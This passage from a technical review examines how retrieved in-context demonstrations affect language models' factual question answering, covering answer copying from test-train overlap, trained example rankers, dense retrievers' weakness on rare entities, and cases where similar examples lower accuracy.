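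A control experiment could separate the first of these from the others. Researchers could give the model an instruction that specifies the form of the answer, then compare retrieved demonstrations with random ones that ask for the same kind of fact, such as the birthplaces of unrelated people. Both sets would show the same type of answer, so any remaining advantage for the retrieved ones would have to come from their closer connection to the question.

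## Studies of whether retrieved examples contain the answer

A retrieved example is most closely connected to a question when it contains the answer. A search for similar questions will rank any that ask for the same fact near the top, and their answers enter the prompt with them. The risk of giving the model the answer this way is widespread because most studies search the full training set of the dataset they test on, as Luo and colleagues note in their survey.

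### GPT-3 with its nearest training questions

GPT-3's accuracy at classifying film reviews ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of demonstrations. This led Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, to look for a better way of choosing them. Their method, KATE, is a dense retriever that turns questions into vectors with a version of the language model RoBERTa. It scores each training question by how close its vector vᵢ is to the test question's vector v, using one of two measures:

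distance: sᵢ = −‖v − vᵢ‖

cosine: sᵢ = (v · vᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖vᵢ‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first measure is the negative straight-line distance, so closer questions score higher. The second is the dot product divided by both lengths, so only the directions of the vectors matter. KATE puts the k highest-scoring questions and their answers into the prompt, closest first. The search compares only the questions, so it finds an example with the right answer only if its question is similar to the one being asked.

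In a first test on 100 questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 46.0% with the ten closest training questions as examples and 31.0% with the ten farthest. The farthest examples don't seem to have lowered its score, since it scored 28.6% with random examples on the full test set. This comparison is rough because a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

The full results cover three question sets, with answers scored by exact match. GPT-3 received 64 demonstrations for Natural Questions and WebQuestions but 10 for TriviaQA, because 64 did not fit in the prompt.

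| Method | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, random demonstrations | 28.6% | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| Nearest question's answer, without GPT-3 | 24.0% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| KATE, general encoder | 40.0% | 47.7% | 57.5% |
| KATE, encoder also trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 40.8% | 50.6% | 60.9% |
| KATE, encoder trained further on ratings of sentence similarity | 41.6% | 50.2% | 62.4% |

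With the last encoder, KATE beat random demonstrations by 13.0 points on Natural Questions, 9.2 on WebQuestions and 3.2 on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, it also beat them with as few as five examples, and the order of the examples made little difference. Scores ranged from 41.6% to 42.8% across five orders.

The size of the candidate pool mattered more. Liu and colleagues drew pools of 1,000 to 70,000 questions from the Natural Questions training set. KATE's score rose as the pool grew, while the score with random demonstrations hardly changed. A larger pool contains closer matches of every kind, including questions that ask for the same fact.

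The second row of the table is a baseline that uses no language model and gives the answer of the nearest training question. Taking a majority vote among the 64 nearest (10 for TriviaQA) scored about the same. Because KATE did far better, Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 and the retriever work together. But this could be as simple as GPT-3 answering from memory when it can and copying from the examples when it can't. On Natural Questions, KATE with the general encoder scored 11.4 percentage points higher than random demonstrations. Copying would produce that gain if GPT-3 had been missing just under half of the 24.0% of questions for which the nearest training question had the right answer.

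The baseline probably also underestimates how many answers are available to copy. One test question asks which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on. KATE retrieved a training question that asks almost the same thing, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". The reference answer is "Persian garden", so the baseline gets no credit for copying the retrieved answer. GPT-3 could still use the example, and answered "The Persian gardens". With random demonstrations, it had answered "Shalimar gardens".

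### Repeated questions in the test sets

Cases like the Mughal garden question are common. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often they occur in the same three datasets. They used a program to find test questions that share an answer with any training question. Paraphrases are harder to detect automatically, so for 1,000 test questions from each dataset, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and looked for one that asked the same thing. Two people checked a sample of 100 and agreed 93% of the time.

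Lewis and colleagues also built a lookup system that, much like KATE's baseline, returns the answer to the nearest training question. They used the question encoder from Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions with a paraphrase in the training set | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |
| Test questions that share an answer with the training set | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
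| Lookup accuracy, all questions | 26.7% | 28.9% | 26.4% |
| Lookup accuracy, repeated questions | 69.4% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| Lookup accuracy, only the answer is shared | 7.0% | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| Lookup accuracy, no shared answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A system that only returns answers from its training data will score zero on questions whose answers aren't in that data. On Natural Questions, about nine tenths of the lookup system's correct answers were to repeated questions.

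These repeats exist because the datasets' makers divided their questions at random. Many people type the same question into a search engine, so one person's wording can land in the training set and another's in the test set. For example, the training set includes "who played pink in the movie the wall", and the test set includes a question about who played Pink in "pink floyd the wall". Of 100 such pairs that Lewis and colleagues examined, 81 differed by only a word or two. Another 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 required more. In one of the harder pairs, both questions are about the island of Lindisfarne, but one asks where two saints lived and the other mentions a monastery and a folk-rock band.

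When the prompt contains such a paraphrase, the model can match the two questions and repeat the answer without any knowledge of the subject.

Copying could explain most or all of KATE's gain on Natural Questions. If the 13.0 points came entirely from the 32.5% of questions that are repeated, accuracy on those questions rose by 13.0 / 0.325 = 40 points. Starting from GPT-3's average of 28.6%, that would take it to about 69%, almost exactly the lookup's accuracy. The same calculation for WebQuestions gives a rise from 41% to about 74%, slightly below the lookup's 79%. GPT-3 may have started above its average on repeated questions, since things that many people ask about tend to be well known, and would then have had less to gain from copying. That might be why the gain on TriviaQA was so small even though a third of its questions are repeated.

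Wang, Yang and Wei (2023) found a similar pattern across tasks in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*. They gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations on each of 30 datasets, and retrieval helped much less than average on tasks that depend on knowledge or reasoning. The only exception was Natural Questions, where BM25 raised the score from 21.5% with random demonstrations to 37.6%. On two sets of school science questions, it changed the score by only 0.6 and −0.1 points.

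Wang and colleagues noticed that some Natural Questions test items paraphrase training questions. They kept the dataset because it is widely used and the other questions are informative, but they did not score the paraphrased questions separately. This overlap probably accounts for much of the exception, though the science questions also differ in being multiple-choice, so demonstrations provide less information about the form of the answer.

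### Whether copying explains GPT-4's gain

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved by BM25 raised GPT-4's accuracy on Natural Questions by 8.2 points. Their candidate pool had only 1,000 questions, so it should have contained far fewer repeats than the full training set of 79,168.

Lewis and colleagues found an average of 2.8 duplicates for each repeated question. If r is the share of test questions that are repeated, d the number of duplicates each has, N the size of the training set and n the size of a random pool drawn from it, then the share of test questions with at least one duplicate in the pool is approximately

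r · [1 − (1 − n/N)ᵈ]

With r = 32.5%, d = 2.8 and N = 79,168, this gives the following estimates.

| Questions in the pool | Test questions with a duplicate in the pool |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 5,000 | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 10.2% |
| 30,000 | 23.9% |
| 70,000 | 32.4% |

The values in the middle rows are probably too high, because some questions have many duplicates and others only one. For a pool of 1,000, copying answers from duplicates would add only about 1 point, even if BM25 found every duplicate and GPT-4 would otherwise have got all of those questions wrong.

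This estimate assumes that the pool is a random sample of Natural Questions. Yu and colleagues drew it at random from a smaller version of the dataset with 11,476 training questions, so the estimate holds if that version was also selected at random. In the worst case, the smaller version kept every duplicate, and about 7% of test questions would have a duplicate in the pool. But GPT-4 already answered 46.8% of questions correctly with random demonstrations. If it did equally well on the questions with duplicates, copying could add at most about 4 points, which is still less than half of the gain.

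GPT-4 could also have copied an answer from a different question, such as a country or year that is correct for both. When the lookup searched the full training set, it gained only about 2 points this way (7.0% of the 31.1% of questions that share only an answer with a training question). Five demonstrations offer more chances to copy than one, but a pool of 1,000 contains far fewer shared answers. Copying answers therefore probably explains only a small part of GPT-4's improvement on Natural Questions, although it may explain most of GPT-3's.

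### What else a similar example can carry

A demonstration can contain useful information even when its answer differs from the one the model needs. The overlap counts miss all the examples below.

| Test question | Retrieved example | What the example adds |
|---|---|---|
| What is the major cause of seasonal changes? (tilt of the Earth's axis) | A question about what results from the Earth's tilt, answered with seasonal changes in the climate | The same fact in reverse |
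| What city was Zeus the patron god of? (Olympia) | Where was the statue of Zeus at Olympia located? In the Temple of Zeus | The same entity, and the answer's name inside the question |
| Where did the Dewey decimal system come from? (Melvil Dewey) | Where did the name Jack Russell come from? Reverend John Russell | The same relation, and a person as the type of answer |

The first example comes from Wang and colleagues and the other two from Liu and colleagues. In the seasons example, the demonstration supplies the fact as fully as a paraphrase would, although its answer is different. The Zeus example is less clear, because the demonstration mentions Zeus and Olympia together but doesn't call him its patron. GPT-3 answered "Athens" when given random demonstrations. It may have taken "Olympia" from the retrieved demonstration, or the mention may have helped it recall a connection it had stored.

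On the Dewey question, random demonstrations led GPT-3 to answer "the library of Congress", apparently because it took "where" to mean a place. The retrieved examples, which were questions about the origins of other things, showed that the answer could be a person. GPT-3 had surely learned something about Melvil Dewey already, so the retrieved examples corrected its reading of the question without supplying a fact.

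A similar example can also show the expected level of detail. The Natural Questions reference answer for the release date of the second *Guardians of the Galaxy* film is "may 5 2017", so "2017" fails exact match. A retrieved example about another film's release could show that the answer should be a full date, while five random examples might not include a date.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 a table of a basketball player's college statistics and asked for a sentence describing it. With random demonstrations, GPT-3's sentence included his points and a made-up senior year at the University of Texas. KATE retrieved sentences about two other players that listed points, rebounds and assists but contained none of his numbers. With those sentences as demonstrations, GPT-3 reported all three statistics for the right player.

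*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) provides the best test of how much the answer type contributes. It tested BERT, an older kind of model that fills in a missing word in a sentence, on completing facts such as a person's birthplace. Adding ten random examples of the same relation, none of which contained the correct answer, raised average accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%, with 11.8% of answers changing from wrong to right and 5.9% from right to wrong.

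Cao and colleagues then tested whether the examples helped BERT choose among answers of the right type. For a question about a birthplace, for example, they ranked only cities by the probability BERT gave each one. The examples moved the correct answer up this list for 33% of questions, moved it down for 31%, and left it in place for the rest. BERT had learned from the examples to name a city, but they did not help it find the right one. This counts against the idea that examples improve recall, at least for a small model and examples chosen only by relation. The researchers did not test models like GPT-4, or examples retrieved for their similarity to the person in the question.

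### Studies that separate new questions from repeated ones

The calculations above rely on averages. Scoring repeated and new questions separately, or removing the examples that contain the answer, would give more direct evidence. No study covered here does either with retrieved demonstrations on open factual questions, but several run similar tests.

Liu and colleagues split their table-description results by whether the table shared column names with the training set. They scored the sentences with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words match a human-written reference. KATE with the general encoder raised the score from 31.2 to 47.8 on tables that shared column names, more than twice the gain on the other tables, where the score rose from 25.6 to 32.9. The table in the prompt supplies the facts, so this result is mostly about which facts the model includes and how it words them.

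*GitOfThoughts* (2026) scored examples by their cosine similarity to the test problem. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 53.0% of the problems without examples. Retrieved near-duplicates, with similarities of about 0.85 or more, added 12 to 13.5 points. Examples from the same subject or unrelated subjects, with similarities of at most 0.22, added nothing. The researchers had expected worked examples to help if they used the right method but had a different answer, and these did not. The result may not carry over to factual questions, because an example without the answer can still show what type of answer is expected, such as a birthplace.

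The same experiment shows that models don't always copy an answer in the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model reached only 65% even when given the exact solution. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* found nearly perfect copying, with accuracy of at least 98.6% in every subject when the demonstrations gave the method for the test problem. The estimate for GPT-4 assumed perfect copying, which may be nearly right for a strong model but too optimistic for a weak one.

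Researchers studying retrieved passages already use Lewis and colleagues' labels to score the groups of questions separately. *Optimizing Test-Time Query Representations for Dense Retrieval* (2022) compares two ways of improving a passage search on WebQuestions. The new method scored 1.5 points higher than the alternative on questions with no overlap, but lower on repeated ones. An average over all questions would have hidden this difference, and the same could happen with demonstrations.

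Some researchers now check for overlap before they run a test. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compared 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 pieces of subtitle text. No pair reached 0.8, the threshold for a near-duplicate, on any of four similarity measures. A check like this would catch most of the repeats in Natural Questions, which differ by a word or two. It could miss pairs like the two Lindisfarne questions, which share few words.

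### The experiment that is missing

A direct test could start from the 3,000 test questions that Lewis and colleagues checked by hand. Researchers would sort them into questions that repeat a training question, questions that share only an answer with the training set, and questions that share neither. They would then ask a current model every question with random demonstrations and with retrieved ones. Each group needs the random demonstrations as a baseline because repeated questions may be easier. If similar demonstrations help because the model copies from them, the gain over random ones should be large for repeated questions and close to zero for questions that share neither.

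The third group would still include some demonstrations that contain the answer in their questions, as in the Zeus example. A further condition would therefore remove every example that mentions the answer anywhere. The remaining examples may still hint at the answer. When Cao and colleagues gave BERT retrieved passages, its accuracy rose from 30.4% to 41.4%, and it was still 35.7% after they blanked out the answers. BERT could predict the missing word from the rest of the text in 60% of the blanked passages. A person would have to read at least a sample of the remaining demonstrations to check that they don't imply the answer.

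Removing examples that contain the answer also makes the remaining ones less similar to the question, which could lower accuracy even if the model does not copy answers. To control for this, researchers could remove equally similar examples that do not contain the answer and see whether accuracy falls as much.

About 360 of the 1,000 Natural Questions items (36%) would fall in the group with no shared answer. If, for a fifth of these questions, retrieval changed whether the model answered correctly, the standard error of the gain would be about 2.3 points, small enough to detect an 8-point effect but not a 3-point one. Combining all three datasets would give nearly 1,100 such questions and reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points.

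The results should also be divided by how rare each fact is, for instance with Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, which cover Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Questions that many people ask are probably more often about well-known subjects than obscure ones. Lewis and colleagues likewise expect common answers, such as countries and public figures, to appear less often among the questions with no shared answer. If so, retrieved demonstrations are least likely to contain the rarest facts, at least in datasets built from people's searches. A dataset drawn from a database could be different, because the pool and the test set may each contain several facts about the same obscure person.

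## Comparisons of retrievers and the harm done by poor examples

Whether solved questions help a model with a rare fact depends on which ones the retriever puts in the prompt. BM25 and ordinary dense retrievers pick the questions most similar to the test question, but these aren't always the most useful. Several groups have therefore trained retrievers to pick examples that make a language model more likely to answer correctly.

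### Training a retriever on the model's answers

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, developed an early version of this method. For each solved question in a training set, they used BM25 to find 50 others with similar answers. They then put each of the 50 in a prompt by itself and had a language model calculate a score:

s(e) = P(y | e, x)

An example's score is the probability of the correct answer given that example and the question. The researchers labeled the five highest-scoring examples good and the five lowest-scoring bad, then trained a dense retriever to rank the good ones higher. The trained retriever needs only the question, so it works even when the answer is unknown.

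One comparison of retrievers used the task of translating ordinary sentences into formal notation, such as turning "call Zoey's wife" into a nested command. On one dataset, GPT-Neo got 7.3% right with random examples, 52.9% with examples chosen by BM25 and 64.2% with examples chosen by a trained retriever. Examples help so much here because the model can copy pieces of an unfamiliar notation from them, so the gains may not carry over to questions that require recalling a fact, such as a birthplace.

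Wang and colleagues extended the approach to 30 datasets, including factual ones. They added a scoring model that is given the correct answer and learns to predict which candidate examples help the language model. They then trained the dense retriever to reproduce those scores without the answer. The table gives LLaMA-7B's results with eight examples. The "closed-book" questions, which the model must answer without a passage, come from Natural Questions and two sets of school science questions.

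| Source of examples | Closed-book questions | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Average of 30 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 29.0 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| Random | 40.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 |
| BM25 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 61.3 |
| E5, a ready-made dense retriever | 49.0 | 53.6 | 61.4 |
| Rubin and colleagues' method | 48.4 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 48.7 | 72.5 | 66.5 |

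Training on feedback raised E5's score for judging sentences by 19 points but did not improve its score on closed-book questions. Wang and colleagues found that the trained retriever mostly picks examples with the same pattern or label as the test question, which helps with classification. They suggest that closed-book questions depend more on what the model has memorised.

This is indirect evidence against the idea that examples improve recall. Training rewards the retriever for choosing examples that make the right answer more probable for any reason, so if some solved questions reliably helped LLaMA recall facts, the retriever could have learned which ones. But LLaMA-7B is a small model that may have stored few rare facts, and BM25's examples had made almost no difference on the two science sets, so the retriever had little to learn from them.

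GPT-3.5's closed-book score was 79.3 with examples from the same retriever and 75.3 with examples from BM25. That comparison leaves out E5, so the 4-point difference may come from using a dense retriever rather than from the training.

### Yu and colleagues' ranker

Yu and colleagues also trained on a model's answers, but they judged each example as part of a growing prompt instead of alone. They split the solved questions at random into a candidate pool and, for most datasets, 200 practice questions. For each practice question p, BM25 selects 20 candidates from the pool, and the ranker gives every candidate e a score:

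h(x) = W · BERT(x) + b

S(e | p) = exp(h(e) · h(p)) / Σ exp(h(e′) · h(p))

BERT turns a text into a vector, which W and b then transform. Training adjusts only W and b. The sum runs over all the candidates, so their scores add up to 1.

GPT-4 first answers the practice question with no examples, then with the top-ranked one, then with the top two, and so on up to k examples:

k = min(5, number of candidates with S > σ)

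The threshold σ starts at 0, so early questions get all five. When example eⱼ joins the prompt, it earns a reward Rⱼ of +1 if GPT-4's answer is then right and −1 if it is wrong. Training changes W and b to reduce the quantity

L = −Σ Rⱼ · log S(eⱼ | p)

This raises the scores of examples with a reward of +1 and lowers the scores of those with −1. If a right answer turns wrong when eⱼ arrives, the threshold also rises to that example's score:

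σ = S(eⱼ | p)

From then on, only candidates with higher scores take part in the training.

The lymphedema question, on which GPT-4 switched from "maybe" to "no" at the third example, shows how this works. Suppose σ was 0.08 and the three examples had the invented scores below. The last column, R − S · ΣR, shows which way training pushes the dot product h(e) · h(p) for each example. ΣR is the sum of the three rewards, here 1.

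| Example added | Score | GPT-4's answer | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching for cancer patients | 0.16 | maybe (right) | +1 | +0.84 |
| Binge drinking in pregnancy | 0.12 | maybe (right) | +1 | +0.88 |
| Breast cancer drugs and heart disease | 0.09 | no (wrong) | −1 | −1.09 |

The ranker learns to prefer the first two examples to the third, and σ rises from 0.08 to 0.09. But the example about binge drinking received a reward even though GPT-4 was already right before it was added. The same happens on any question that GPT-4 answers correctly throughout. On a question it never gets right, every example receives a penalty, including ones that would help on other questions. A reward based on the change in the answer would avoid both problems.

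The threshold mainly saves money. The first 20 practice questions used 300 examples, because each question needs five prompts, with one, two, three, four and five examples. Later batches used far fewer. Over ten batches, the total was between 34% and 65% of what PromptPG, an earlier trained ranker, used on three of the datasets. PromptPG always shows GPT-4 five examples and rewards the set as a whole.

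### What the ranker's gains consist of

The ranker raised GPT-4's average accuracy on the five datasets to 76.2%, compared with 73.2% for plain BM25 and 73.4% when a GPT model reordered BM25's results. It beat the best alternative by 3.3 points on hate speech and 2.2 on climate tweets, with standard deviations between runs below half a point. The evidence is weaker on the two datasets that test stored facts. The gain was 2.9 points on T-REx and 2.6 on Natural Questions, but the ranker's scores had standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.9 points over three runs.

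Yu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using only the hate speech dataset and PubMedQA.

| Method | Hate speech | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 87.5% | 78.9% |
| PromptPG | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| PromptPG with BM25 preselection | 86.9% | 79.1% |
| Rewards for each example, no preselection | 81.2% | 80.1% |
| Rewards for each example, with preselection | 92.4% | 80.6% |

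On hate speech, both trained rankers did worse than BM25 alone when they searched the whole pool. Preselecting examples with BM25 added 11.2 points to Yu and colleagues' version, and rewarding each example separately added 5.5 points to PromptPG with preselection. So the ranker mostly corrects a keyword search. Accuracy rose and then fell as BM25 preselected more examples. Neither dataset tests recall of rare facts, so these comparisons can't show which part of the retriever matters for them.

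Yu and colleagues trained the ranker on hate speech about national origin, then tested it unchanged on the other four datasets, which gives a better idea of what it learns.

| Dataset | Best other method | Trained on hate speech | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 78.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Climate tweets | 83.2% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Natural Questions | 55.0% | 57.2% | 57.6% |
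| T-REx | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.0% |

The researchers see this as a practical advantage because nobody has to retrain the ranker for each dataset. Hate speech data contains no information about which solved question would help GPT-4 recall a date or a birthplace, yet the ranker trained on it did almost as well on Natural Questions as one trained on that dataset. It must therefore have learned something general, such as how to better judge whether two texts are alike.

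One case from Yu and colleagues suggests that labels still matter. The PubMedQA question is whether muscle power is related to running speed with changes of direction, and the correct answer is "yes". PromptPG and the new ranker each chose five examples, and three were the same. GPT-4 answered "no" with PromptPG's set and "yes" with the new ranker's. Yu and colleagues describe the new ranker's other two examples as more informative, but the labels are a simpler explanation. PromptPG's set began with two examples answered "no", while the new ranker's began with four answered "yes".

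The ranker can't help if the knowledge is in neither GPT-4's training text nor the pool. It can also only reorder the 20 examples that BM25 passes to it, so if BM25 misses the one relevant example, the result is the same as if the pool lacked it.

### Retrievers have a long tail too

Dense retrievers learn from text, so they can also be weak on names that rarely appear in their training data. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* with EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about 24 kinds of fact from Wikidata. They compared the recall@20 of BM25 on Wikipedia passages with that of the dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues had trained on Natural Questions.

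| Questions | Dense retriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Who is … married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |

The researchers then grouped people by how many Wikipedia links pointed to them. The dense retriever did well on the most common names but quickly got worse as names became rarer, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity. Rare names help BM25 because it gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever encodes the name in a vector along with everything else in the passage, so passages about two obscure engineers may get nearly the same vector.

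Rarity explains only part of the dense retriever's low recall. When Sciavolino and colleagues trained it further on birthplace questions that shared no names with the birthplace test, its recall on the test rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25, so it had learned to handle that kind of question. But the training made it worse at other types of question, and its recall on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%.

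Combining keyword search with dense retrieval avoids that trade-off. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), adding BM25's scores to those of a dense retriever raised recall@20 on EntityQuestions to 73.3%, compared with 70.8% for BM25 alone and 56.6% for the dense retriever alone. A second dense model, trained to imitate BM25, reached 69.4% alone and 74.0% when combined with the first.

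Newer dense retrievers are much larger, but they still perform worse on rare subjects. Zhang and colleagues compared several of them with RPDR, the retriever they trained for such subjects. The table shows recall@10 by subject frequency.

| Retriever | PopQA, rare subjects | PopQA, frequent subjects | EntityQuestions, rare subjects | EntityQuestions, frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
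| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% | 42.9% | 57.3% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 88.7% | 49.3% | 70.5% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% | 54.6% | 62.7% |

On PopQA, NV-Embed beat BM25 by 36 points on questions about frequent subjects but trailed it by almost 8 points on questions about rare ones. On EntityQuestions, NV-Embed and Gemma were slightly ahead of BM25 on rare subjects with ten retrieved passages, but slightly behind with twenty.

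To build RPDR, the researchers generated questions from Wikidata facts about less popular subjects. Contriever turned each question into a vector, and a second model tried to reconstruct the question from the vector alone. They kept the questions it could reconstruct accurately, on the theory that those are easier to learn from, and trained Contriever further on them. Training on randomly chosen generated questions instead gave a recall of 66.8% on PopQA's rare subjects, so about two thirds of RPDR's 22-point gain over Contriever came simply from training on such questions. The generated questions used templates like those in the test, and Sciavolino and colleagues had found that training on questions with similar templates helps by itself.

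RPDR learned to distinguish names such as John X and John XIX, but still had difficulty with unusually spelled names. Sending each question to either RPDR or BM25, depending on the question's features, improved results further.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how easily retrievers find particular subjects without using a fixed set of questions. For each subject x, they took the subjects linked to it in Wikidata and used each one's opening Wikipedia paragraph as a query. For example, a church might have a link to Romanesque architecture. They hid x among 799 subjects with no link to the query and checked whether the retriever ranked x in the top 50. The retrieval probability score (RPS) is the share of queries for which it did:

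RPS₅₀(x) = (number of linked subjects t that rank x in the top 50) / (number of linked subjects)

Contriever's average was about 11%, compared with about 6% (50/800) for guessing. Some newer retrievers did much better, but all of them had subjects that they consistently missed. A simple model could estimate a subject's score from its vector alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 between estimated and measured scores. The misses are therefore systematic and can be fixed in advance. Taghavi and colleagues built Argus, which adds a short description from Wikipedia to documents that mention a subject with an estimated score below 0.3. This improved rankings on three difficult benchmarks by an average of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

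The subjects were sampled at random, not for rarity, so these results don't show that the missed ones are obscure. All the subjects also had an English Wikipedia page. Argus needs such a description, and the most obscure subjects are the least likely to have one.

### Why this matters most for rare facts

A weak retriever reduces the benefit of retrieval where a model has most to gain. Suppose that without retrieval, a model gets 80 of 100 questions wrong about rare subjects and 40 of 100 wrong about frequent ones. Suppose also that Contriever finds answers as often as it does on PopQA, that it succeeds equally often on questions the model knows and doesn't know, and that the model uses every answer Contriever finds. Retrieval then corrects about 42 of the errors on rare subjects and 32 of those on frequent ones. The gain is still larger for rare subjects, but retrieval fixes only 52% of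 the errors on them, compared with 80% for frequent ones.

These studies all searched for passages, but the problem is different when searching for demonstrations. If the pool contains another question about Oskar Brennholt, the retriever has to match his name, and a dense retriever may miss it. If the pool contains nothing about him, the best example is probably a birthplace question about someone similar, so it doesn't matter if the retriever can't distinguish one obscure engineer from another. Sciavolino and colleagues found that their dense retriever placed passages for birthplace questions close together. This makes the right person's passage hard to find, but it could make it easier to find birthplace questions to use as examples.

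Retrievers' weakness on rare names should reduce the number of demonstrations that supply a fact more than the number that show what kind of answer to give. The pool is also less likely to contain anything about a rare subject, so few demonstrations for long-tail questions should supply a needed fact. If demonstrations still help with these questions, most of the help probably comes from showing the form of the answer or prompting the model to recall what it already knows.

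### When examples make answers worse

Similar examples can also lower accuracy. The clearest case in Wang and colleagues' study is the WSC273 dataset, which asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. LLaMA-7B scored 74.4% with random examples and 64.5% with examples retrieved by BM25. Such questions usually come in near-identical pairs with different answers, so a very similar sentence may lead the model to the wrong answer. LLaMA-7B scored 79.5% with examples from the retriever trained on the model's feedback, which suggests that this retriever had learned to avoid misleading matches.

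On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the trained retriever did worse than random selection. Many SQuAD questions share a passage, and the retriever kept returning examples built on the same one. Luo and colleagues list both similarity and diversity as goals of retrieval, but most of the systems in their survey choose all the examples in a single step. Such a system doesn't compare the examples with each other, so its five best matches may be nearly the same.

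In Yu and colleagues' comparison, SuRe did worse on factual questions than GPT-4 without any examples. SuRe, which was designed for retrieved passages, has a GPT model summarise the retrieved text in support of each possible answer and then choose the answer with the most convincing summary. On Natural Questions, it scored 32.0%, compared with 44.2% for GPT-4 without examples and 55.0% with BM25's examples in the normal format. On T-REx, the respective scores were 39.8%, 42.6% and 62.1%. SuRe presumably had to work from the same pool of solved questions, which rarely contain evidence about the test question. Examples that help as demonstrations can therefore do harm when a system treats them as evidence. GPT-3 had a similar problem on PopQA with related paragraphs that lacked the answer.

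The largest drop appears in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write their own instructions from past attempts. For comparison, the study also gave small current models three worked examples, either random or retrieved for similarity. In four settings, it tested both against a prompt with no examples.

| Model and task | No examples | Three random | Three retrieved |
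|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, competition maths | 87.5% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 4, competition maths | 67.7% | 77.9% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 4, following detailed instructions | 39.8% | 34.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3, finding a name in a list | 31.3% | 46.1% | 44.0% |

Ministral's fall from 68.1% to 26.5% is an exception, as retrieved and random examples differ by less than 4 points in the other three rows. Even Gemma's improvement in maths may be due to formatting. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the required box, and it scored about 91% without examples when a second model extracted its answers.

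The retrieved examples were problems that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and their solutions were much longer than those of the random examples. To test whether length caused the fall, the researchers used one retrieved example instead of three, which made the prompt about as long as one with three random examples.

| Examples for Ministral | Average prompt length | Accuracy | Answers that matched an example's instead |
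|---|---|---|---|
| Three random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One retrieved | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The last column shows that Ministral often gave the answer to one of the examples instead of the test problem. Excluding those answers, it was right about 74% of the time with three retrieved examples and 80% with three random ones, so most of the collapse came from answering the wrong problem, not from poorer mathematics. The test can't fully separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, because a prompt with one example also has fewer problems that the model could confuse with the test problem.

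In another experiment, the researchers wrote a new version of each test problem that needed the same method but had a different final answer. Giving the model this version as a single worked example raised accuracy well above the level with no examples or with unrelated ones. The researchers then lengthened the prompt by repeating this example or adding unrelated ones. Accuracy rose further at first but eventually fell below the level with no examples, even when the prompt's only examples were copies of the matching one, so length alone can do harm.

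Short factual demonstrations should be much safer. Five question-answer pairs are perhaps a hundred words long, and Ministral still got most problems right with prompts of thousands of tokens. HotpotQA, which supplies several passages with each question, is the closest thing to a factual test in this study. Compared with no examples, three random ones changed the score by −0.4 points for Qwen3, −1.2 for Gemma 4 and +4.0 for Ministral. Ministral tended to give long answers that failed exact match, so its gain may again have come from a change in how it worded its answers.

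### Retrieving only for long-tail questions

If retrieved text sometimes does harm, a system could leave it out when the model already knows the answer. Mallen and colleagues' adaptive retrieval did this using Wikipedia page views. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Long-tail Knowledge in Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models*, proposed a score that doesn't depend on identifying the subject. Slightly simplified, it is

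GECE = |M − p̄| / (α · (ḡ · g))

M measures how closely the model's answer matches the reference, and p̄ is the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, so the numerator is large when the model is confident and wrong. In the denominator, α is the average word frequency, g is the gradient (the direction in which training on this question would change the weights), and ḡ is the average gradient for the dataset. Rare words and an unusual gradient make the denominator small and the score large. A question about the African footballer of the year in 2014 scored 34.6, and one about who has played Raoul in *The Phantom of the Opera* scored 112.7.

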